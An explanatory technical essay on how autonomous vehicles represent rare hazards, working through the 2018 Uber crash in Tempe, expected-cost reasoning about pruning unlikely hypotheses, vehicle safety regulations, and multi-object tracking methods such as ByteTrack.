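# Representing low-probability hazards in perception and planning for autonomous systems

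## How autonomous systems perceive, predict and plan: the 2018 Tempe crash

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions from sensor data. Self-driving cars are the best-known kind; others include warehouse robots, planetary rovers and unmanned aircraft. Such a machine builds a simplified picture of its surroundings, typically a set of objects with positions, speeds and likely movements, and uses it to plan. A self-driving car, for example, has to simplify because it has only a fraction of a second to decide and its sensors produce many false signs of objects. Most of what these systems leave out looks unlikely.

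This is usually harmless, but it can be very dangerous with a low-probability hazard, which is an event that is unlikely at any given moment but would cause serious harm if the system acted as though it could not happen. One example is a person walking across a main road at night, far from any crosswalk. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber encountered this hazard in Tempe, Arizona, and killed the pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's internal data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows to a tenth of a second how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

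Engineers have traditionally divided driving into stages, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Sensors collect data, and a localisation layer works out where the vehicle is on a stored map. Perception then detects objects, classifies them and estimates their speed. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle (the vehicle the system controls), and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage passes a summary to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this one of the design's weaknesses, because the summaries that reach the planner may omit information that was in the sensor data.

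### The vehicle, the road and the timeline

The vehicle was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light. It drove itself only on routes Uber had mapped in advance. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

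At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, where the speed limit is 45 mph. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The vehicle recorded the following data over the next few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Planning |
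|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between next lane and static | Slowdown for a planned right turn |
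| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response to her |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | No response to her |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert; plan for gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

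### Detection and classification

Detection means deciding whether something is there. A detector usually gives each candidate object a confidence score and passes on only those above a threshold. This stage worked in Tempe. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and ten feet out from the median kerb, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later.

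Detection can fail by itself, though, and even a short lapse can cause a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes simulated drives with Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned accordingly, then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and replanned as if the road were empty. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could no longer avoid the collision. In another, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. Such false detections are why developers cannot simply set the threshold very low.

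Classification attaches a label to the detected object. Uber's system had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", meaning unknown. Later stages based their assumptions about the object's movement on its label. The software changed the woman's label more than half a dozen times in under five seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian.

NTSB gives two accounts of why the system did not classify her as a pedestrian, and they are not fully consistent. In one passage, the reason is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Elsewhere, the investigators write that the system could identify pedestrians in such places but would not predict that they would cross, and they treat the missing label as an ordinary perception error in a task that is hard for any system. The second account is more plausible because the software had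 a rule for predicting the movement of people it had classified as pedestrians away from crosswalks, and that rule would never have applied if the system could not classify anyone there as a pedestrian.

### Tracking and path prediction

A single sighting gives an object's position. To get its velocity, the system must track the object, which means recognizing sightings at different times as the same object. A few seconds of tracking would have shown an object moving steadily across the lanes.

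Uber's software recorded these earlier positions, but it stopped using them to predict an object's path whenever the object's label changed, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. The software therefore treated the woman as a new object after each reclassification. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, an analysis of responsibility for the crash, attribute the failure to predict her path to this repeated loss of tracking history.

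Path prediction then combined whatever history was left with a "goal", the typical aim of an object of that type. Three rules decided what happened in Tempe:

1. An object in a travel lane with the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" generally received the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic.
2. An object with the label "other" received no goal. The software treated it as static, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it already stood in the car's path.
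3. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk received no explicit goal either. The software could still project a crossing from the person's observed velocity, provided it kept detecting and classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Under these rules, each prediction suited the label the system had given the pedestrian but not what she was actually doing. At 3.9 seconds before impact, just as she entered the lane beside the car's, the software labeled her a vehicle and expected her to travel along that lane, parallel to the Volvo. When the label changed to "other", it expected her to stand still. The system generated several possible paths for each object, but neither the goals nor the truncated histories produced a path across the car's lane until she was almost in it.

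*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the Tempe crash to show that a wrong predicted path does not by itself establish how much of the fault lay in prediction and how much in classification, and proposes asking what would have happened if one component had worked properly. The timeline allows a rough attempt at this. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the third rule could have projected her crossing from her velocity. A steady "bicycle" label seems less likely to have helped. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for the last full second of that period the software had some tracking history, yet it still predicted travel along the lane. This suggests that the assumed goal outweighed the observed sideways movement. Keeping the history through every relabelling would have supplied more evidence of a crossing,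 but it is hard to be confident from these data that this would have been enough without also changing the goals.

### Motion planning and emergency braking

Motion planning chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed to avoid the predicted paths of everything around it. For most of the approach in Tempe, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's lane, so the planner did not react to them. The car began to slow slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

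At 1.5 seconds before impact, the object was partly in the car's lane, and the system classified it as "other" and therefore static. The planner generated a manoeuvre to pass on its right. This would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but the woman was walking from left to right, towards the side where the car planned to pass. By 1.2 seconds, the system had again classified her as a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and the swerve was no longer possible. The system registered an emergency only at this point, 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

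The system then suppressed its own braking for one second. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take control, though the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The design defined an "emergency" as any situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³.

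After the pause, the software braked up to those limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because the design did not allow maximum braking merely to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

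Both the one-second suppression of braking and the jerk limit reduced how much the car could slow down. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Without the suppression, the car would have hit her more slowly, if at all, but it would have spent nearly all the remaining time building up to its maximum permitted braking. More time was lost earlier, in the four seconds when nothing the planner received indicated that she might cross.

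### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had altered most of the rules described above. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and treated crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber removed action suppression in steps and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² to about a third of a second.

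At the investigators' request, Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, this version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version contained other changes too, so the result does not show which repair caused the improvement. Uber also told NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but that was at speeds up to 25 mph, so it is weak evidence about a 45 mph road like the one in Tempe.

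### The probable cause and the organisation

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these software faults. She was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and her account was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

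Most of the contributing factors were organisational. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The Board traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's testing group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and it seldom reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at operators. The Board also listed as factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Ryan et al. note, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court.

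Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, a backup that could respond to pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not rank two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results probably overstate how well its system would have performed.

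The Board found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of its software's limitations, including its inability to classify this pedestrian and predict her path. "Anticipated" is a fair description, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered the situation. By one measure the event was still very rare, since the ten-year crash history for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths. Uber knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it, while the software had no goal to represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

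### Belief, hypothesis, mode and pruning

The crash also illustrates most of the terms needed for the rest of the subject. A *hypothesis* is one possible explanation of the sensor data, such as "this object is a pedestrian". A *belief* is the set of probabilities a system assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has sensed. A *mode* is one distinct kind of future in a prediction, such as the pedestrian continuing across the road, the pedestrian stopping, or the object travelling along its lane. *Pruning* means removing hypotheses or modes from consideration, usually because their probability is low.

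The published timeline gives labels but no probabilities, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose that about four seconds before impact, the system had assigned these probabilities to the possible labels and estimated how likely each kind of object was to cross into the car's path.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of crossing if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
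| Other | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives a 15.5 percent chance that the object will cross, which is enough to justify slowing down. If the system prunes every hypothesis below 10 percent, it drops "pedestrian" and redistributes that label's probability among the other three, and the chance of a crossing falls to 11.6 percent. If it keeps only the most probable label, "vehicle", the chance falls to 1 percent. The evidence is the same in all three cases, but the hazard was spread across several hypotheses other than the most probable one, so keeping only that one removed nearly all of the hazard from the estimate.

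### Where a possibility can drop out

There are five main places where this kind of loss happens.

1. The detection threshold. An object whose confidence score falls just short does not exist for any later stage, as in the Apollo simulation.
2. The single label. Once perception reports "vehicle" and nothing else, prediction cannot weigh what a pedestrian might do. Tempe is the standard example, made worse there because each new label also cut off the evidence gathered under the old one.
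3. A limit on the number of hypotheses or samples. Computing time is short, so a system that does keep alternatives keeps a fixed number of them, and the least probable go first. Random sampling has the same effect without anyone choosing it: among 100 sampled futures, an event with a probability of one in a thousand turns up at all less than 10 percent of the time.
4. The most likely path. A planner that receives one forecast per object has nothing to go on if the object does something else. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a case from 2023, in which a Cruise robotaxi's learned model predicted that a pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The pedestrian stopped in a traffic lane instead, and a vehicle in the adjacent lane struck the pedestrian before the robotaxi did.
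5. The training data. A learned model can struggle with an event when, as Nebot and Berrio Perez put it, the relevant examples are "sparse or absent in the dataset". Hand-written rules can have the same gap, and Uber's list of goals did.

A possibility lost at the first of these usually can't be recovered, because later stages receive only what earlier ones pass on. The last is the hardest to notice from inside the system, because the possibility was never represented and so no step discards it.

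End-to-end systems go from sensors to actions in one trained network, so engineers have no obvious point at which to see that a hypothesis has been dropped. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as a significant challenge. The network can still drop hypotheses internally, because many end-to-end systems keep learned versions of the same stages, according to Guan and colleagues. A system that learns to copy a single recorded path may also average over several possible futures.

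## Deciding which rare hazards a system must represent

A driving system cannot keep track of every possibility, so its designers need a rule for what it may drop. The simplest rule is to delete any possibility whose probability falls below a cut-off of, say, 1 percent. The argument against relying on such a cut-off follows.

1. A good plan does well across all the states the world might be in, with each state weighted by its probability.
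2. A rare state can dominate that weighted sum if the harm in it is large enough.
3. A planner cannot weigh a state that an earlier stage has deleted.
4. So the choice of what to delete has to depend on probability and stakes together.

Judging plans by their expected loss is standard in decision theory. Some engineers would give the worst outcomes extra weight, but that usually strengthens the case for keeping rare hazards. A planner cannot respond to a state that has been deleted from its belief, unless engineers have written caution into the planner itself. In Tempe, the planner received almost nothing to indicate that the woman might cross. If engineers set a lower speed limit beside parked vehicles, for instance, the car will slow down there even if its belief contains no hidden pedestrian. The engineers weighed the probability and the stakes when they wrote that rule.

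### The parked-van example

A car is about to pass a van parked at the kerb. Once in every 1,000 passes, a person steps out from behind it. The car can keep its speed, slow down or crawl. The penalties below are invented and use arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost if nobody steps out | Cost if someone steps out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Slow down | 2 | 502 | 2.5 |
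| Crawl | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Slowing down is the best choice. A planner that considers only the most likely future, in which nobody steps out, compares costs of 0, 2 and 60 and keeps its speed. Its prediction will be correct 999 times in 1,000, but its average cost per pass will be 7.5 units higher than that of a planner that accounts for the pedestrian. Decision analysts call this difference the expected value of including uncertainty.

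A probability cut-off of 1 percent would exclude this pedestrian. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would include her, but the system would also have to represent many harmless possibilities. Suppose a plastic bag blows out from behind the van ten times as often as a person steps out. The planner can ignore the bag, because hitting it would do almost no harm.

The break-even probability of a precaution is the hazard probability above which the precaution is worth taking. If *p* is the chance that someone steps out, keeping speed has an expected loss of 10,000*p* and slowing has an expected loss of 2 + 500*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/9,500, or 1 in 4,750. Crawling is better than slowing only when 2 + 500*p* exceeds 60, which means *p* is above 11.6 percent. Between those two probabilities, the car should slow down.

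### When a hazard can safely be dropped

The same reasoning gives a general test. Take the action the planner would choose if it had deleted the hazard, and compare it with some more cautious alternative. Let *k* be the extra cost of the alternative when the hazard does not occur, and *g* the amount it saves when the hazard does occur. The alternative is better when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *k*.

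The hazard can be dropped safely if this is false for every alternative the vehicle has, because the planner then chooses the same action with or without it. If it is true for even one alternative, dropping the hazard leads to a worse choice. For the van, *k* is 2 and *g* is 10,000 − 502 = 9,498, which again gives 1 in 4,750.

A system therefore does not have to represent a hazard just because the outcome would be terrible. If a sound-looking tree is equally likely to fall on the car at any speed, and there is no other route, the planner gains nothing by representing the tree. The hazards a system must represent also change from moment to moment. A car that has already stopped for a red light can ignore a pedestrian who would matter a great deal if the car were moving.

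Hazards that each pass the test can fail it when combined. Suppose the van's driver, a passenger and a child walking by each step out once in 10,000 passes. Each possibility is below the break-even probability, so a system that checked them one by one would delete all three. Their combined probability is about 1 in 3,333, which is high enough to justify slowing down. The test therefore has to cover the whole group of hazards the system would delete.

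Applying the test exactly requires evaluating the plans with the hazard included, which is the work that pruning was meant to avoid. Engineers can often use bounds instead. They can omit the hazard if its highest plausible probability, multiplied by the greatest loss a precaution could prevent, is less than the smallest loss that any precaution would itself cause. They can do this calculation in advance for a class of situations, and keep any hazard for which the bounds are inconclusive.

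### Objections to the argument

Nobody could list every conceivable hazard, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry, a manhole cover lifting or a horse bolting, and a car would not have time to consider them all. But a planner only needs to distinguish between hazards that call for different actions. The driver, the passenger and the child can share one entry, "someone may enter the lane from behind this van", and the test above removes many of the other hazards. This is only a partial answer, because somebody still has to think of each entry. For example, "someone may enter the lane" does not cover a road surface that gives way.

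**Tiny probabilities are hard to estimate, but a rough estimate can be enough.** An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a particular van could easily be wrong several times over, but in this example the error would rarely matter. Slowing is best at any probability between 1 in 4,750 and 11.6 percent, so the estimate could be more than four times too high or a hundred times too low without changing the decision. When an error does change the decision, underestimating the hazard is worse than overestimating it. A car that slows when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 wastes about 1 unit per pass, while a car that keeps its speed when the true rate is 1 in 100 loses 93.

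The objection is stronger when the stakes are also guesses. Anyone can justify a precaution by rating the harm as severe enough, or dismiss it by rating the harm as minor. Observation may not settle the matter either, because an engineer would need about 14,200 passes without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 4,750. It helps to set the acceptable level of harm before arguing about individual hazards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That figure limits the total risk but doesn't specify how much of it any one hazard may contribute.

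A rare hazard is safe to leave out if the system can always react in time once the hazard becomes visible. If the car could always stop in time, keeping speed would no longer carry a penalty of 10,000 when someone stepped out, and there would be little reason to slow down beforehand. Whether it can stop depends on speed and distance. For emergency manoeuvres, the EU regulation assumes that a car with seated, belted passengers begins to brake after 0.1 seconds, takes 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then decelerates at 6 m/s². Under these assumptions, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, and one at 30 km/h needs about 8. If a person steps out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits them at roughly 34 km/h. To avoid this collision, the faster car would have to slow down before the pedestrian is visible.

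A car can represent a hazard without taking the most cautious action available. If it took that action for every hazard, it would stop moving. This is a serious worry in practice, and it led Uber to suppress emergency braking for a second. In the van example, crawling has a cost of 60, six times the expected cost of ignoring the pedestrian, so the argument for representing the pedestrian is also an argument against crawling past every van.

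Designers may underestimate the cost of slowing. Suppose they set it at 2 because they considered only the delay to the passenger, while the true figure, including the risk to traffic behind, is 12. With the true figure, slowing would have an expected cost of 12.5, and keeping speed would be the better choice. The break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 790. A planner that uses the lower figure will brake too often, even if it represents every hazard.

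### Known hazards and hazards nobody has listed

Engineers can apply the expected-cost test only to hazards that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses this limit. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means avoiding harm that can occur even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may miss a cyclist while working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers component faults. EU law makes the same distinction, defining "operational safety" to cover missed and false detections, fog, rain, shadows, and foreseeable errors by passengers and other road users.

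ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Analysts examine the system's functions for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness. One example is an area next to the lane that is hidden by a parked van. Once analysts have found such a condition, the scenario is a known hazard, and they can change the software, restrict where the car drives, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can only search for unknown hazards, through varied testing and long drives, until they have reason to think that few remain.

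Under this division, the Tempe pedestrian was a known hazard that Uber had left out of the software's goals, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

To handle hazards that nobody has listed, a system needs a more general rule, such as assuming that any unidentified object might start to move in any direction, up to some maximum speed. This maximum speed is hard to choose, because if it is too high, the car will brake for every bin and traffic cone. Uber's software instead treated objects labelled "other" as static.

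IEEE 2846, another standard from 2022, sets out the assumptions a safety model must make about the bounds of other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, such as how fast they may travel, how hard they may brake and how long they may take to respond. It leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators. The model must allow for any behaviour within these bounds, however unlikely, but may disregard behaviour outside them.

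Unlike the expected-cost test, this method excludes hazards using bounds agreed in advance. Outsiders can check a fixed bound much more easily than a probability that a car computes while driving. But a bound does not directly account for how burdensome a precaution would be. A car could ignore a cyclist travelling slightly faster than the assumed maximum, even where slowing down slightly would have prevented the collision.

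### What the law requires a vehicle to expect

EU law puts numbers on some of these assumptions. The 2022 regulation sets the following minimum requirements for ordinary roads, leaving aside motorways.

| Behaviour the car must allow for | What the car must achieve |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless another vehicle has cut in |
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at car speeds up to 60 km/h |
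| A cyclist in plain view crosses at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at car speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Reduce the speed of impact by at least 20 km/h |

Manufacturers must derive further scenarios from expert analysis and from data. They cannot leave out a scenario just because it is unlikely. The regulation's "critical scenarios" include conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", and the system must handle every reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenario. Manufacturers should not limit the values they test to those found in databases. In the regulation's example of scenario analysis, a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk is a routine event, and the car responds by yielding, slowing or stopping.

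The last row of the table is the parked-van example, and its requirement is weak because a car travelling at 50 km/h could meet it and still hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians and cyclists, which is a reason to slow down before anyone appears, but it does not quantify this requirement. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that the tests in the draft concentrated on other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

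The rules for automated parking are stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that parks itself, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The tests include objects placed behind curves and at the foot of ramps. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This ties the hazard to the sensors' capabilities, but it matters more who might be in a car park, including a crawling toddler whom the sensors may not detect.

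A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 becomes binding on the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country decides whether to put into its own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in early December. The formal notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

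Both texts require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) calls this standard central to the framework. The texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a drafting record on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes this approach as deliberate. In effect, manufacturers write most of the hazard list, and the authorities audit whether it covers what is reasonably foreseeable.

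Officials are still working out what that means. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 went to the forum's session that month. One drafting proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, was that safety cases should allow for children and animals, who cannot be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules or vehicle signals. The UN text also restricts excessive caution, through a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. The UK wanted the guidance to make clear that ordinary acts such as waiting at a turn do not breach that provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

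Rules for automated driving vary by country. The United States had no federal safety rule for it as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but as of July 2026 the government had yet to write much of the detailed legislation under it. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft global template, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

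### Models that propose physical events

A list written in advance can include "falling object", but it can't specify which object in a particular scene looks likely to fall. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to identify that object. Their standard example is a light fixture hanging loose from a ceiling above a clear floor, where a robot that considers only present obstacles will walk underneath. The same reasoning could apply to a loose load on a lorry, although the experiments involved a walking robot and no road vehicles.

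The system works in four steps:

1. The model receives a short video clip and measurements of how the objects have been moving. It describes the physical interaction, then names the object, how it is attached, what may happen to it and when. For the fixture, it might answer that the object is loose and will fall at some time in the next 8 seconds.
2. A simple physics model takes up to 17 possible release times from that interval and calculates where the fixture would be at each later moment.
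3. The system draws a danger zone around those positions. It adds a margin based on the errors in 1,000 earlier runs, chosen so that the zone should contain the object throughout in at least 95 percent of new runs, provided these resemble the earlier ones.
4. A safety filter checks whether the robot could brake and stay out of the zone. If the robot's intended movement would make that impossible, the filter alters the movement as little as it can.

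If a prediction is missing, the system uses an earlier prediction that is still valid or starts an emergency response, rather than treating the way as clear.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with falling fixtures, stacks knocked over by a rolling ball, and toppling dominoes. In 150 trials per method, the full system avoided collisions 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent for a filter that used the same braking manoeuvre but had only the obstacles' current positions. In one fixture trial, the predictive system began to brake almost 3 seconds before the fixture came away, while the comparison robot walked on and collided with it.

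This is good evidence against always waiting for a hazard to enter the robot's path, but the size of the gap depends partly on the simpler filter used for comparison, which added an object to its map only when the object's lowest point was within 0.55 metres of the floor. A robot that tracked the fixture from the moment it came loose would have had more time to react. The error margin made little difference; removing it led to one more failed trial out of 150.

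The study also does not measure the downsides of caution. It counted a robot that stopped and never reached its goal as safe, so needless stops do not show up in the headline figure. This matters because the method does not estimate how likely the fixture is to fall. Once the model has proposed the fall, the filter guards against it, however unlikely it is. To apply the parked-van reasoning, the system would also need that probability and a measure of the downsides of stopping.

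The method also doesn't solve the problem of unlisted hazards. The researchers specify in advance which objects the system covers, and they exclude hazards outside that set as well as events that the robot itself causes. The model can propose that a fixture will fall only if the fixture is on the list. Road speeds would add to the difficulty, because the system requests a new prediction once a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in that time.

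## Keeping unlikely explanations in perception and tracking

Perception software reduces the sensor data to a single interpretation at several points. At each point, there is an alternative method that keeps more of the evidence but usually leaves more false objects to deal with later.

### Weak and overlapping detections

Most trackers keep only the detections that score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, because low-scoring boxes contain a lot of background. But a real person's score also drops when they are partly hidden. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as other people block the view. A threshold of 0.5 removes this person once the score falls to 0.4, even though the detector found them in every frame.

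ByteTrack postpones the decision. It works with tracks, each of which is a series of sightings that the software attributes to one object, and does the following for every video frame:

1. Divide the detections into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group.
2. Predict where each tracked object should be by now, using a Kalman filter, a standard method that extrapolates from an object's estimated velocity and corrects the estimate with each new measurement.
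3. Match the high-scoring detections to the tracks.
4. Match the low-scoring detections to the tracks that are still unmatched. This step uses only the overlap between the predicted and detected boxes, because the appearance of a half-hidden object is unreliable.
5. Start new tracks from the leftover high-scoring detections, and delete the leftover low-scoring ones as background. Keep an unmatched track for 30 frames in case its object reappears.

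Zhang and colleagues added this procedure to nine existing trackers, and a standard measure of how well a tracker keeps each object's identity rose by 1 to 10 points. In CenterTrack, one of the nine, the number of identity changes fell from 528 to 144. These changes can affect safety because an object with a new identity may lose its history, as happened in Tempe with each new label.

The weakness is that step 5 lets a faint detection continue a track but never start one. Newer trackers keep this rule. *GRACE* (2026) accepts scores down to 0.3 for a pedestrian it is already following but requires 0.5 for a new one, to limit false identities. The tracker for drones in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) also deletes a new, tentative track the first time it fails to find a match. Someone who is half hidden from the start, like the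 person behind the parked van, could therefore score 0.4 in ten successive frames without ever being tracked. Track-before-detect methods address this by adding up faint signals along plausible paths before deciding whether anything is there, which takes more computing.

*ByteTraX* (2026) describes ByteTrack as one of the most widely used trackers, but finds that its tracks still break often when confidence fluctuates. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) points out that ByteTrack's second round of matching also leaves out tracks that are already lost. A pedestrian who disappears briefly and reappears as a weak detection will therefore not be matched. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026), a survey, gives BoostTrack as an example of a tracker that doesn't use weak detections at all.

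Keeping weak detections helps only if the detector produces useful ones. *Toward Scalable, Flexible Scene Flow for Point Clouds* (2025) estimates how points in a lidar scan are moving by tracking objects, and uses a low confidence threshold to miss as few objects as possible. Two detectors with the same average precision, the usual summary score, can perform very differently at such a threshold, because one may find many more real objects at low confidence. A team that chooses its detector by average precision alone could easily overlook this difference.

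A detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set limit, which can remove the box around a second real object. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two pedestrians of equal height walk side by side with their centres 0.4 metres apart, each in a box that is 0.8 metres square from above, their overlap is one third. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, set the limit at 0.25 for one driving dataset and 0.1 for another, and either setting would delete one pedestrian's box. They wanted to remove unwanted boxes, whereas the detector they used has a more permissive limit so that it misses fewer objects. A gentler method lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it, which leaves the tracker a weak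 detection to match.

### How long to remember an object

Many trackers stop tracking an object that they haven't detected for a few frames. Wang and colleagues found that one such tracker, tested on Waymo's driving data, made 2,891 identity changes for vehicles, all but one of which came from ending a track too early. The other came from confusing two vehicles. With their own tracker, which never ends a track and keeps predicting where the unseen object would be, the number fell to 114. *CLIFT* (2026) cites this work as evidence that how a tracker manages the life of its tracks can matter more than how it matches detections.

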